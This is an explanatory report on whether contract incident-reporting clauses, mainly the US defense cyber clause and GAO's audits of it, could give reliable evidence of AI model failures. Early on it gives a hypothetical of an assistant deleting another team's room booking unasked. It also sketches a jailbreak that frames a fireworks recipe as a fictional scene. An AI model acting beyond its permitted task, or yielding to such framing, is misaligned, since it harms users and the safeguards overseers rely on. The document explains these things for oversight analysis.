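# Incident reporting clauses in contracts as evidence of AI model failures

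## How a contract can oblige a company to report incidents

A reporting clause is a contract term that requires a supplier to tell its customer, or a body the customer names, about certain incidents. US defense contractors have worked under one for cyber incidents since 2013. On 19 October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, put into effect a contract term for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. This makes it a practical question whether reporting clauses can provide reliable evidence of how AI models fail in everyday use.

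An overseer (the customer, agency or regulator that should learn from the reports) wants to know how often deployed models fail, in what ways, how much harm follows and whether the repairs last. The vendor, the company that supplies the model or a service built on it, holds much of that information. Usually the model runs on computers that the vendor owns or rents. The vendor can log what users typed and what the model did, it operates the filters that flag suspicious requests, and it receives complaints from all its customers. Each customer sees little beyond its own staff's use. If a customer downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the customer can keep the logs and the vendor may see nothing.

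A model misbehaves when it does something harmful or forbidden that no user asked for. For example, a clerk asks an assistant to find a free meeting room, and the assistant deletes another team's booking to free one up. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a chatbot refuses to explain how to make fireworks at home, so the user asks for a scene in which a chemist teaches an apprentice, and gets the recipe. A person misuses a model when they use it for a harmful or forbidden purpose, with or without a jailbreak. For example, a fraudster has a model write a letter in a bank's name asking customers to confirm their passwords.

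One event can be both a jailbreak and misuse, but a tester who jailbreaks a model to find its weak points is not misusing it. The fraudster may not need a jailbreak, because a letter from a bank looks like ordinary office work. The two also leave different evidence. The team that lost its room will probably notice and complain, but the fraudster's victims see only a letter and cannot tell whether a model wrote it, or which one. The vendor's logs may be the only record of both the letter and the account used to write it.

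### Contract, statute and voluntary sharing

An overseer who wants such information from a company can put the duty in a contract, rely on a law, or ask.

| | Contract | Statute | Voluntary sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes a report | The company that signed, and subcontractors that accepted the same term | Every organisation within the law's definition | Nobody |
| Who receives it | The customer, or a body the customer names | The agency the law names | Whichever body the company chooses |
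| Who enforces it | The customer | The agency and the courts | Nobody |
| Whom it cannot reach | Companies without such a contract | Organisations outside the definition | Any company that prefers silence |

US cybersecurity has both voluntary and mandatory incident reporting. The government long relied on companies to report voluntarily, but in 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links this change to major attacks such as those on the software supplier SolarWinds and the Colonial fuel pipeline. The act will require operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which may subpoena a company that ignores its questions. This requirement cannot take effect without a detailed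 rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the rule, which was still under White House review in November 2026. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. Other organisations may report voluntarily, and CISA can protect what they submit from disclosure.

A 2015 law supports voluntary sharing by shielding companies that share information about cyber threats from some lawsuits. It was due to expire in December 2026, and Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that three dozen business groups were pressing Congress to renew it.

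A buyer can write a reporting term into its next contract without waiting for a legislature, but a government can still take years to adopt a standard one. Most federal agencies outside defence still have no common reporting clause for sensitive unclassified data. A proposed clause would require contractors to report unauthorised access within 72 hours of discovering it. A lawyer interviewed for *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) traced the effort back to a 2010 executive order. Contracts do give the government a strong means of enforcement. Lawyers told Starks that contractors who fall short of the proposed rules could face penalties under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that obtain public money by false claims. Since 2022, the government has increasingly used that law against contractors with poor cyber defences.

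Contract and statute also overlap more than the table suggests. The US Department of Defense (DoD) justified its reporting paperwork in *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information, Cyber Incident Reporting, and Cloud Computing* (2019), which cites two acts of Congress as the basis for the defense duty. A provision in the defense budget law for 2013 covers contractors with clearance for classified work, and one in the law for 2015 covers contractors on whom military operations depend. Congress decided that these companies must report, and DoD wrote the duty into their contracts so that a contracting officer, the official who signs and enforces a contract, can hold them to it. Companies that report to DoD voluntarily fill in the same form, and their reports go into the same database.

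A reporting clause binds only the companies that sign it, and only for the incidents its wording covers. An AI vendor that sells nothing to the government has no contractual duty to report to it, and a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no contract with most of the people who run it. If a vendor's clause with an agency covers only events under that contract, it does not require the vendor to tell the agency when the same model fails in the same way at a bank.

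### The defense clause, step by step

The defense clause is 252.204-7012 in DoD's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. DoD introduced it in November 2013 to cover only unclassified technical information with military or space uses. In August 2015, DoD widened it to cover other sensitive unclassified information and contractor support that military operations depend on.

The clause number is still current. In February 2026 DoD moved the surrounding cybersecurity rules from part 204 to part 240 and deleted or renumbered some neighbouring clauses, but it left this one where it was, as the law firm Miles & Stockbridge explains in *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. The June 2026 version, in DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), has the same reporting paragraphs as the codified text, *Safeguarding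 Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). DoD revised the surrounding rules again by September, but none of the changes listed in Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028* concerns incident reporting.

The clause protects "covered defense information". This is unclassified information that law or government policy requires people to safeguard, and that either comes from DoD with a marking or arises in the contractor's work on the contract. Drawings of an aircraft part are a typical example. A covered system is any unclassified system on which a contractor stores, processes or transmits this information. Contractors must also report incidents that impair their ability to provide support the contract designates as operationally critical, such as airlift or sealift. DoD leaves the clause out of contracts that are solely for off-the-shelf commercial products.

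A contractor must report cyber incidents, and the definition is broad. It covers any action through a computer network that results in a compromise or in an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or its information. A compromise includes cases where unauthorised disclosure or copying "may have occurred", so a contractor cannot wait for proof that somebody stole a file before reporting.

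A contractor must report an incident within 72 hours of discovery, but DoD does not define "discovery". In 2019 a commenter asked DoD to start the clock only when a contractor knows, or should have known, that covered information was harmed or very probably harmed. DoD declined, replying that contractors must report known or potential incidents within 72 hours with whatever information they have, and send updates later. It said the period effectively balances speed against the difficulty of early investigation, but gave no figures to support this. An industry source told Starks that 72 hours is largely a policy decision and does not come from any study of what works best. An earlier draft of the proposed civilian clause allowed eight hours, and the Aerospace Industries Association wants that clause to allow thirty days.

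When a contractor discovers an incident, it must look for evidence that covered information was exposed. It must identify the affected computers, servers, data and user accounts, and check other systems on its network that the intruder may have reached. The contractor files the report on a DoD website, where a form sets the required fields, and the person filing needs a digital certificate that DoD accepts as proof of identity. Under the two statutes, a report must cover the technique the attacker used and the information at risk; a contractor that provides critical support must also assess whether it can still meet its obligations. DoD estimated that a report takes between a few minutes and eight hours to complete.

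If the contractor finds and isolates malicious software, it must send a sample to the DoD Cyber Crime Center, a forensic and analysis unit, and must not send it to the contracting officer. It must also preserve images (exact copies) of the affected systems, along with relevant monitoring logs and captured network traffic, for at least 90 days after the report, during which DoD can request the material or decline it. DoD can also demand access to further information or equipment needed for forensic analysis. These terms let investigators check a contractor's report against evidence from the affected systems.

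DoD must protect a contractor's trade secrets and any details that identify the company, but it may share information with others affected by the threat, law enforcement and those helping with the response. Under DoD's *204.7302 Policy* (2026), officials must not treat a report by itself as evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate. However, the incident can still count as one factor in an overall assessment. The contracting officer must consult DoD's cybersecurity staff before judging compliance.

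**Subcontractors.** A main contractor must put the same clause into any subcontract that involves covered information or critical support, a duty called flow-down. Each subcontractor must do the same in its own subcontracts. A subcontractor reports directly to DoD and gives the company above it only the report's number, so it need not show a business partner the details of its breach. A contractor that puts covered information on an outside cloud service must ensure that the cloud company also follows the reporting and preservation terms.

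### From event to evidence

An incident becomes evidence only if several steps succeed. If an intruder copies drawings from a subcontractor's server, for example, people have to detect the intrusion, recognise it as reportable and send a report. The report must be complete enough to use and reach someone who can act on it.

The links up to sending can go into a formula:

**expected reports = N × d × q × r**

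N is the number of reportable events, d is the chance that someone detects an event, q is the chance that someone recognises a detected event as reportable, and r is the chance that a recognised event leads to a report. Coverage, the share of reportable events that companies report, is d × q × r. In an invented example where N is 1,000, d is 0.5, q is 0.6 and r is 0.7, coverage is 21% and the overseer can expect 210 reports.

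Because the factors multiply, coverage can never exceed the smallest of them. If companies detect one event in ten, coverage will be 10% or less, even if the penalty is severe enough to make them report every event they recognise. The defense clause affects detection only indirectly, by requiring contractors to follow a federal security standard that includes logging and monitoring. The 72-hour reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a contractor that never notices an intrusion does not breach it.

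Even when the trigger is broad, a company may not recognize a reportable incident if it is unsure what the trigger covers. An engineer who finds malware on a server, for example, must know whether the server held covered information. The commenter who wanted the clock to start later complained in 2019 that this was often ambiguous, and DoD answered that contractors could ask for clarification. Seven years later, an industry source told Starks much the same about the wider government category of sensitive data, which agencies do not always mark clearly. The 2019 commenter also objected that the certificate requirement limits who in a company can file a report and might make the deadline harder to meet. DoD kept the requirement to keep communication secure.

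The overseer sees only the number of reports, and very different situations can produce the same number. The 210 reports in the example could also come from 300 events with 70% coverage. If companies in the first case buy better monitoring and d rises from 0.5 to 0.8, reports rise from 210 to 336 although nothing has become less safe. A fall in reports could mean that fewer incidents occurred or that companies stopped looking for them.

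Average coverage can hide differences between types of event, which matters particularly for AI. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 events are conspicuous misbehaviour, like the deleted booking, with coverage of 40%, and the other 500 are quiet misuse, like the bank letter, with coverage of 2%. The overseer then receives 200 reports of misbehaviour and 10 of misuse. Total coverage is still 21%, but someone who treats the reports as a representative sample will conclude that misuse is rare, when it makes up half of all events.

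The formula does not include completeness or delivery. An overseer can study completeness from a sample of submitted reports alone. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, used such a sample in *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) to measure how complete and how prompt contractors' reports were. But a sample of reports cannot be used to measure coverage, because it contains no unreported incidents. To measure coverage, an overseer needs a list of incidents from another source, such as intrusions that government investigators discovered themselves, and has to check how many of them the contractors had reported.

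## How many incidents contractors left unreported

An overseer cannot count unreported incidents just by asking contractors, because contractors do not know about intrusions they never noticed. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the few cases in which an investigator compared contractors' reports with someone else's record of the same events.

### The Transportation Command inquiry

US Transportation Command moves American troops and equipment around the world, and private companies do much of the work. Commercial airlines provide more than 90% of the military's passenger capacity. The command began writing its own incident reporting clause into information technology contracts in 2010, three years before the defense clause existed, and extended it to transport contracts in October 2012. The clause covered more than 80 companies, which had sent the command two reports by August 2013.

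In April 2013 the Senate Armed Services Committee began investigating how many intrusions into contractors' systems US Transportation Command didn't know about. It adopted its report, *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*, in March 2014. Investigators asked 11 contractors (six airlines, three shipping companies and two computer services companies) what intrusions they had suffered in the first half of 2013 and how they had decided whether to report them. Eight knew of no intrusions. The other three listed 32, including one from that August. DoD or the FBI linked 11 of the 32 to an "advanced persistent threat", the official term for a skilled and patient attacker who often works for a foreign government. The command knew about one of those 11 intrusions.

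Investigators also gave the FBI a list of 79 contractors subject to the clause and asked which ones it had notified of an intrusion between June 2012 and May 2013. They asked three DoD agencies similar questions.

| Agency | Events it knew of at the 79 contractors | Events linked to advanced attackers | How many of these the command knew of |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 20 intrusions and other events, at 16 companies | 15, of which at least nine were successful intrusions | 1 |
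| Air Force Office of Special Investigations | 13 of the FBI's 20 | 11 | 1 |
| Defense Security Service | 8 intrusions at companies on the FBI's list | 7 | 0 |
| Cyber Crime Center | 10 successful intrusions, at 6 companies | 8 probable, 2 suspected | 1 |

The committee combined both sets of answers and counted about 50 successful intrusions and other events in one year. At least 20 were successful intrusions by advanced attackers, and officials attributed all of these to China. The command knew about two of them. (The inquiry's introduction gives the number as one, probably because the second intrusion hit an affiliate that was not among the 79 companies.) The committee could give only a minimum because the Defense Security Service and the Cyber Crime Center could not tell whether the intrusions they had recorded were the same ones the FBI had recorded.

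So the command knew of at most a tenth of these intrusions. Some of the 20 may have fallen outside the clause, so this share does not exactly measure the clause's coverage. But the two reports the command received are poor evidence that the clause worked, because both companies told the committee that they had not considered the incident reportable and had sent the report anyway, in one case "out of an abundance of caution".

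Much of the underreporting came from the clause's wording. The clause covered suspected intrusions that "affect DOD information" on a contractor's unclassified systems. The command meant any intrusion that gave access to a system holding such information, but none of the contractors that discussed the clause with the committee read it that way. One airline thought it had to report an intrusion only if the intruder did something to the data, such as stealing or corrupting it. A supplier of computer services reported none of its four intrusions because it applied the clause only to a single network that a subcontractor ran. The command later called that reading unreasonable. A main contractor that read the clause the same way found, after the committee asked, that contract documents were also stored on other subcontractors' networks and on its own.

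Another supplier had suffered 24 of the 32 intrusions that the contractors listed. Its contract included the clause only as an option, which the command had never exercised, so the supplier had no duty to tell the command about them.

Even under the command's reading of the clause, contractors did not have to report an intrusion into a network that held no DoD data at the time. Airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet promise to make aircraft available to the military in a crisis, and some of them hardly fly for it in peacetime. The committee calculated that such airlines accounted for more than 57% of the value of the fleet's long-range international passenger commitments in 2011. A foreign government could break into one of these airlines' networks in peacetime and keep its access until a war, and the airline might not have to report it.

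The clause also listed intrusions that appeared to come from an advanced attacker, but contractors could not always tell which ones did. One company examined four intrusions and found too little evidence to decide. DoD later told the committee that advanced attackers were behind them.

The command could have learned of most of the 20 intrusions without contractors' help, since the FBI or a defence agency already knew about nearly all of them. Under a 2011 agreement, the FBI must tell DoD when it learns that such an attacker has hit a defence contractor. The agency that receives the information needs the FBI's permission to pass it on, but nobody asked for permission for the 15 events in the table. The agencies often did not realise that a victim worked for Transportation Command. The command did not tell them which companies it cared about until January 2014, when it sent a list of 80 without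 marking the critical ones. The Cyber Crime Center normally leaves victims' names out of the reports it circulates, so the command could not tell when one of its contractors was involved and it had reason to ask. The committee found no rule that would have stopped the agencies from telling the command.

General Paul Selva, the command's head, responded by promising to require contractors to report any suspected breach, according to Defense One's *After hacks, Transcom to require contractors to report data breaches* (2014). The committee also drafted a provision that told DoD to designate "operationally critical contractors" and tighten their duty to report, according to Gillis's *Hackers enter systems of TRANSCOM contract carriers*. The 2015 defense budget law created such a duty, and the defense clause now covers it. This closes part of the gap, because an airline must report an incident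 that impairs its critical support even if no DoD document was on the network. It is still arguable whether an airline must report an intruder who has got in but not yet done anything.

### Malware that contractors found and did not report

In 2020 Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management product made by SolarWinds. SolarWinds unknowingly sent the updates to its customers, including some defense contractors. The defense clause already required contractors to report any "potentially adverse effect" on a system, but officials at the Cyber Crime Center told GAO that several contractors saw the malware on their systems and did not report it, because they had not seen it run or seen data leave.

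These contractors had detected the event but did not treat it as reportable. Their reading is hard to reconcile with the text, because a foreign intelligence service's hidden entrance to a network is potentially harmful whether or not anyone has used it yet. The officials nonetheless partly blamed the clause, saying that its definitions of an incident and of discovery might not be explicit enough. They may be right, but a company that would rather not report also has a reason to read a definition narrowly, and the officials' account does not establish whether the contractors were confused or reluctant. The case shows that contractors can fail to recognise an incident as reportable even when the reporting trigger is broad. It does not show how often this happens, because GAO does not say how many companies were involved.

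GAO also found a second list of incidents that nobody was using. DoD's network defence teams monitor the connections between DoD's networks and those of some contractors, and log the incidents they find. The teams did not send these records to the Cyber Crime Center, whose officials did not know the records existed. Eight years after the Transportation Command inquiry, DoD could have compared the incidents its own staff had seen with those contractors had reported, but the two sets of records were kept in different systems.

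### What the number of reports can show

Contractors began sending mandatory reports under the wider clause in September 2015, and the Cyber Crime Center had received just over 1,500 by the end of 2021, or about 240 a year. From 2015 to 2021 contractors also sent 4,371 voluntary reports about activity they were not required to report.

Voluntary reports cover more than successful intrusions, so the larger number does not show that contractors tell DoD far more than they must. In the Transportation Command inquiry, nine of the 79 contractors belonged to DoD's voluntary programme, and seven of those nine reported 146 incidents to the Cyber Crime Center in a year. Only ten of the 146 were successful intrusions into a network that held DoD information. The programme also accepts reports of failed attempts, attacks that overload a website and unexplained oddities. In the same period, the command's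 own clause produced almost no reports. The comparison shows that some companies will report many incidents when they trust the channel or get something from it.

When DoD renewed its paperwork estimates in 2022, it raised the number of contractors it expected to report under the defense clause each year from 200 to 580, assuming one report each. The new estimate of 580 reports is more than twice the yearly average for 2015 to 2021. Reporting may have grown, or the two counts may include different things.

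A member of the public who commented on the renewal saw "a disconnect in reporting", saying that DoD estimated the clause covered over 80,000 companies, yet only 2,000 were reporting, on average more than once a month. The commenter had misread the figures, which DoD said also covered other contract terms. DoD added that 99% of the responses were simple declarations about the use of cloud computing. The correction widens the gap, because if 580 companies report in a year and the clause covers 80,000, only about 0.7% of them report anything.

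The count gives only a rough minimum for the number of incidents that contractors recognised. It seems suspiciously low, but on its own it cannot show how many incidents went unreported. Many of the 80,000 companies may hold little or no covered information, and some may have had few or no incidents that year.

### Breaches that outsiders find first

The payment card industry has the kind of second source that DoD lacks. A shop that accepts cards has a contract with a bank, and the bank has one with the card network. Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026), in force since June, requires anyone who handles card data to report a suspected breach to Visa within three calendar days. The shop must also tell its bank immediately, and the bank is responsible for its customers' compliance.

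Visa's terms resolve some questions that the defense clause leaves open. The three days start when a company has enough evidence for a reasonable suspicion, so it cannot wait for an internal review to confirm the breach. A company that is unsure whether card data was involved must report anyway, and Visa then tells it what to do. Visa can also order the company to hire an approved forensic investigator who has not worked for the company in the previous three years. The investigator sends the findings directly to Visa.

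The greater difference is that banks and card networks can notice a breach that nobody reports. They see where customers use their cards and which cards later have fraudulent charges. If several hundred of those cards were used at the same petrol station in one week, thieves probably got the numbers there. The American retailer Target lost the details of 40 million cards in November 2013 and confirmed the breach about three weeks later, after customers and card companies had revealed it.

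Outsiders have discovered many other kinds of breach as well. Verizon, a telecommunications company that studies data breaches every year, found in 2014 that victims still overwhelmingly heard about breaches from third parties, according to eWeek's *Verizon Report Shows Good, Bad News in Data Breach Trends*. For the first time, though, companies' own controls had caught more breaches than fraud detection had, almost entirely because thieves were breaking into fewer shop payment systems. eWeek's *Verizon Puts Data Breaches, Attack Patterns Under Microscope* reports that over ten years, fraud detection had gone from the most common way of discovering a breach to the least common, while law enforcement had moved from last place to first. Fraud detection reveals only thefts that lead to fraud, so it would miss the theft of drawings of an aircraft part.

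In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) measured how often outsiders revealed cyber-attacks on US-listed companies before the companies did. These companies must tell investors about attacks that do material damage. The study covers 276 attacks on 156 companies between 2010 and 2015.

- In 143 cases (52%), the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time.
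- In 47 cases (17%), the company knew about the attack for at least two days and kept quiet until an outsider discovered it.
- In 86 cases (31%), an outsider discovered the attack and the company then called it immaterial, or simply did not respond.

Outsiders therefore came first in 48% of these cases. The data exclude attacks that companies successfully hid, so the true share of withheld attacks could be much higher than 17%.

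Companies also seem to have withheld the more severe attacks. In the month after the news came out, share prices fell by an average of 3.56% for withheld attacks and 0.72% for disclosed ones. Some of the difference may be due to investors punishing companies for hiding attacks, but Amir and colleagues still found a gap after trying to adjust for this. Other measures also suggest that withheld attacks were worse, but the evidence is weaker. On a ten-point severity index, based partly on the type and number of stolen records, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32 (p = 0.09). The companies' own damage estimates were about three times as high for withheld attacks, but there were only 32 estimates and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

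If this pattern also holds for reports under a contract, an overseer would miss the worst incidents more often than the mild ones. It may not hold, because telling investors about an incident moves the share price, while a report to DoD is confidential.

The study also estimates how strongly investors must already suspect an attack before managers will admit to one. Its model assumes that investors mark down the shares of a silent company a little, in case it is hiding something. The markdown equals the probability that the company is hiding an attack multiplied by the average damage from hidden attacks. A manager who wants to protect the share price will disclose an attack only if the damage is smaller than the markdown. The markdown is then a threshold, with milder attacks disclosed and worse ones hidden. If the disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the threshold, their average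 is half the threshold, so an average of 0.72% implies a threshold of 1.44%. Dividing this by the average loss from withheld attacks gives the probability:

**(2 × 0.72) / 3.56 ≈ 0.40**

On this estimate, managers disclose once investors think there is a 40% chance that the company has suffered an attack. The exact figure depends on the even spread and on the 47 discovered cases being typical of all withheld attacks. But the idea that companies speak up when others are already suspicious matters for estimating how many incidents are missing.

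### Estimating the total from two lists

With two lists of incidents, an overseer can estimate how many are on neither. Suppose that contractors report 40 incidents in a year, government investigators find 60 on their own, and 8 incidents are on both lists. Contractors have then reported 8 of the 60 incidents that the government found, or 13%. If they report all other incidents at the same rate, their 40 reports are 13% of the total:

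**40 × 60 / 8 = 300 incidents**

The two lists contain 92 different incidents (40 + 60 − 8), so 208 of the estimated 300 are on neither. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. For example, they might catch and mark 40 fish, return them to the lake, and later catch 60, of which 8 have marks.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident the government finds is as likely as any other to appear in a contractor's report. In practice, both lists will tend to contain conspicuous incidents. Suppose that, besides the 300 incidents in the example, another 300 were so quiet that neither side noticed them. The lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 300, but the true total would be 600 and coverage would be under 7%. When the same incidents tend to appear on both lists, the estimated total is too low and coverage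 looks better than it is. An overseer who compared AI vendors' reports with users' complaints would have this problem, because both lists would contain many deleted bookings and hardly any fraudulent bank letters.

An incident's presence on one list can also cause it to appear on the other. The FBI notifies victims, and a contractor that hears from the FBI may then file a report it would not have filed otherwise. If this raised the overlap from 8 to 20, the estimate would drop to 120 incidents and coverage would appear to be 33%. The behaviour that Amir and colleagues describe has a similar effect, because companies are more willing to report an attack when they expect outsiders to find it.

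The estimate can also be too high. If investigators ignore incidents that contractors have already reported and look for new ones, the overlap shrinks. With an overlap of 4, the estimate doubles to 600 and coverage appears to be under 7%. Poor records also raise the estimate, because clerks miss matches. Two of the agencies in the Transportation Command inquiry could not match their records with the FBI's. Chance also matters when the overlap is small, since 6 matches would give an estimate of 400 incidents and 10 would give 240.

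The inquiry's data give a very rough coverage estimate. The command knew about one of the nine successful intrusions by advanced attackers that the FBI recorded (11%), and one of the 11 that contractors themselves listed (9%). The two percentages are close, but both may count the same report from one airline.

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) applied the method on a larger scale, combining three lists of attacks on Dutch businesses from 2019 to 2022. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Police reports supplied 434 attacks, a company that helps victims recover supplied 69, and websites where attackers expose victims who refuse to pay supplied 61. Removing duplicates left 477 attacks. With a third list, researchers can test whether any two of the lists depend on each other and adjust the estimate if they do.

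In the data Meurs and colleagues used on companies with more than 250 employees, the police list contains 48 attacks and the recovery company's list contains 11, with 10 on both. The two-list formula gives 48 × 11 / 10, or about 53 attacks, which is too low because the three lists together already contain 57. The formula assumes that the lists are independent, but large victims that hired the recovery company almost always went to the police too. Their preferred model allows for this link and estimates 138 attacks on large companies and 219 on companies with 51 to 250 employees. In both groups, about 40% of the estimated attacks appear on at least one list and roughly 35% are in the police reports.

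Even with a third list, the estimates remain uncertain. When the researchers allowed for one more link between lists, the estimated number of unseen attacks on large companies rose from 81 to 169. It returned to 81 when they left out small companies. For small companies, the estimate of unseen attacks ranged from about 1,300 to 7,100, and the researchers called it unreliable. Only 12 of the 332 recorded attacks on small companies were on more than one list, which is very little overlap for this method. DoD would probably face the same difficulty with the small subcontractors in its supply chain.

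## How late and how incomplete the reports were

The evidence is firmer for the incidents that contractors did report, because GAO checked a sample of their reports in its 2022 audit.

GAO counted all reports about the same incident as one case, so the 1,575 mandatory reports from 2015 through 2021 covered 1,443 incidents. It drew a random sample of 168 incidents, with each year represented in proportion. Estimates from this sample for all 1,443 incidents have a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points.

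GAO measured timeliness by comparing the date a company discovered an incident with the date of its first report. It measured completeness by checking four fields in the company's most recent report. It chose those fields after asking Cyber Crime Center officials what they needed most. Using the first report for timeliness and the most recent one for completeness favours the contractors, because a company that sent a nearly empty report on the second day and filled it in six months later would have done well on both measures.

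GAO also held two discussion groups, one with four companies that had more than 500 employees and one with three smaller companies. The Cyber Crime Center found the participants among members of DoD's voluntary programme, so they were probably more cooperative than most contractors. GAO used their comments only as illustrations.

### Lateness and the meaning of discovery

GAO estimated that companies reported 51% of incidents more than four days after discovery, and 20% of incidents more than 20 days after. With the margin of error, the first figure could be anywhere from 43% to 59%.

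The clause allows three days, but GAO had only the dates of discovery and reporting, not the times. A company that discovers an incident on Monday and reports it on Thursday may have taken 50 hours or 90. GAO therefore counted a report as late only if it came more than four days after discovery. This will have missed some reports that were only a few hours late, so the actual share of late reports is probably a little higher than the estimate.

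The missing definition of discovery causes a larger problem. Cyber Crime Center officials told GAO that some companies date discovery from the end of an internal review that validates the incident, which can delay a report by several weeks. Suppose an engineer at a parts maker notices a strange login on 1 March. The security team confirms an intrusion on 22 March, and the company reports it on 24 March. DoD hears about the intrusion 23 days after the first sign, but if the company gives 22 March as the date of discovery, the report appears to have taken two days.

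GAO's figures probably understate the delay between the first sign of an incident and the report, because they depend on these dates, which presumably come from the companies themselves. A company that gives a late discovery date also appears to report faster than one that gives the true date. If the parts maker had honestly given 1 March as the date of discovery, GAO would have put its report among the slowest 20%. No version of the measure includes the time an intruder spent in the network before anyone noticed.

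### Missing answers

The table gives GAO's estimates for the four fields, as shares of all reported incidents.

| Field | Answered | Unknown, unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did the attack succeed? | Yes 36%, no 9% | 55% |
| Did it affect covered defense information? | Yes 57%, no 22% | 21% |
| Which DoD programs, platforms or systems did it involve? | Named 60%, none 20% | 20% |
| Which contract, or which government contact? | Given 87% | 13% |

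At most 45% of the incidents can have had an answer in all four fields, because only 45% had one in the first.

These gaps limit what DoD can learn from the reports as a group. Of the reported attacks with known outcomes, 80% succeeded (36 out of 45). The share among all reported attacks could be anywhere from 36%, if every attack with an unknown outcome failed, to 91%, if they all succeeded. Analysts have no good reason to assume that the unknown cases resemble the known ones. A company may be unable to tell what happened because its logs are poor, or because a skilled intruder deleted them.

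The answers are also hard to reconcile. Companies said that covered information was affected in 57% of incidents, but reported a successful attack in only 36%. So in at least a fifth of incidents, companies reported that covered information was affected but did not report a successful attack. Some companies may have reported information as affected because it was at risk, before they knew whether anyone had taken it.

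DoD relies on later updates to fill such gaps, but companies filed few. GAO estimated that 11% of incidents had a follow-up report. This roughly fits the totals, since 1,575 reports on 1,443 incidents leave 132 follow-ups. Even if every follow-up concerned an attack whose outcome was still unknown, at least 44% of incidents had an unknown outcome and no follow-up. Either these companies never learned whether the attack had succeeded, or they learned and did not report it.

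DoD's own staff also kept incomplete records of incidents on the department's networks. DoD's manual requires 46 pieces of information about each incident, but users had to enter only 13 of them in the database. The rest were optional or had no field.

### Why companies reported late and left gaps

Cyber Crime Center officials said it was unrealistic to expect a company to have all the required information within three days. Participants in the discussion groups agreed that companies know little by then, but considered three days reasonable for a first report.

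This explains why first reports have gaps but not why so many were late, since the clause lets a company report what it knows and add the rest later. Some companies may have waited in the hope of sending a full report. GAO did not compare the completeness of prompt and late reports, so it is unclear whether waiting helped. Based on its estimates, the share of incidents that were both reported late and had an unknown outcome could be anywhere from 6% to 51%.

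The center's analysts contact companies to fill gaps, but officials said this takes a lot of staff time and that companies sometimes do not respond. The center also cannot enforce the deadline, because enforcement is the contracting officer's job.

The same officials said that complete information is generally more important to them than fast information, except when an incident affects a contractor's ability to support DoD. For example, if ransomware locked the scheduling system of an airline that flies troops, the military would need to know the same day, even if the airline could not yet say how the attackers got in.

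GAO recommended that DoD find ways to get more complete and timely reports, and later marked the recommendation as implemented. Since May 2023 DoD has briefed contractors on the importance of reporting, and it offers some of them free security services that detect and block attacks. Both may be useful, but GAO's explanation for closing the recommendation includes no new measurement of lateness or missing answers. DoD also did not change the clause's reporting paragraphs, although its officials had told GAO that clearer requirements would benefit both sides. The figures for 2015 to 2021 may therefore still describe the reports DoD receives, or they may be badly out of date.

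### Eight hours or 72

Three pending rules would extend mandatory cyber incident reporting to many more American companies. They set different deadlines, and none appears to have taken effect by early December 2026.

The strictest rule would apply to federal contractors in general. DoD, GSA and NASA, which jointly write the government-wide purchasing rules, published the proposal in October 2023 as FAR Case 2021-017 (Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2023). Contractors would have to investigate every sign of a possible incident immediately and report to CISA within eight hours of discovery. They would then have to update the report every 72 hours until the clean-up was complete, which means about ten updates for a month-long incident. Companies bidding for new contracts would have to declare that they had submitted all their reports in a "current, accurate and complete manner".

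The agencies accepted that first reports might be incomplete, but argued that even these give the government a chance to limit damage to its own systems and data. They planned to apply the rule to any contract involving information technology, including off-the-shelf products, which the defense clause leaves out. The law firm Wiley Rein noted in *FAR Council Proposes Pair of Major Cybersecurity Rules for Government Contracts* (2023) that the agencies expected the rule to affect about 75% of contractors.

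Three years later the rule is still not final. Morgan Lewis' *Cybersecurity Rules, GSA Fraud Referrals, and the Army’s Janus Program* reported that the government's regulatory agenda set a target publication date of September 2026, but cautioned that the date was an estimate and that the final text might differ from the proposal. No final text seems to have appeared since.

The second rule is the proposed civilian clause on controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not classified. The January 2025 version also had an eight-hour deadline, which applied to suspected as well as actual incidents. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes New FAR CUI Rule* (2025) describes the trigger as any improper access, use, disclosure, modification or destruction of such information. Subcontractors would have had eight hours to tell the company that hired them. Mondaq's *Proposed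 FAR CUI Rulemaking Nears Comment Deadline* reports that many commenters called the deadline unreasonable.

In June 2026 the FAR Council revised its proposed rule, changing the deadline to 72 hours and dropping the requirement to report suspected incidents. It also excluded mishandling, such as a missing label, unless it leads to unauthorised access, disclosure or damage. According to Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), the council wanted to match the defense clause, give contractors time to decide whether an event qualifies, and get more accurate and complete first reports.

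DoD's experience gives little support to the last of these reasons. Its contractors already had 72 hours, often took longer, and still did not know the outcome of most attacks. The new proposal improves on the defense clause in one respect, by requiring a contractor to send a further report if its investigation finds material gaps in the first. This would be a firmer duty than DoD's general expectation of updates, though the summary mentions no deadline for the second report.

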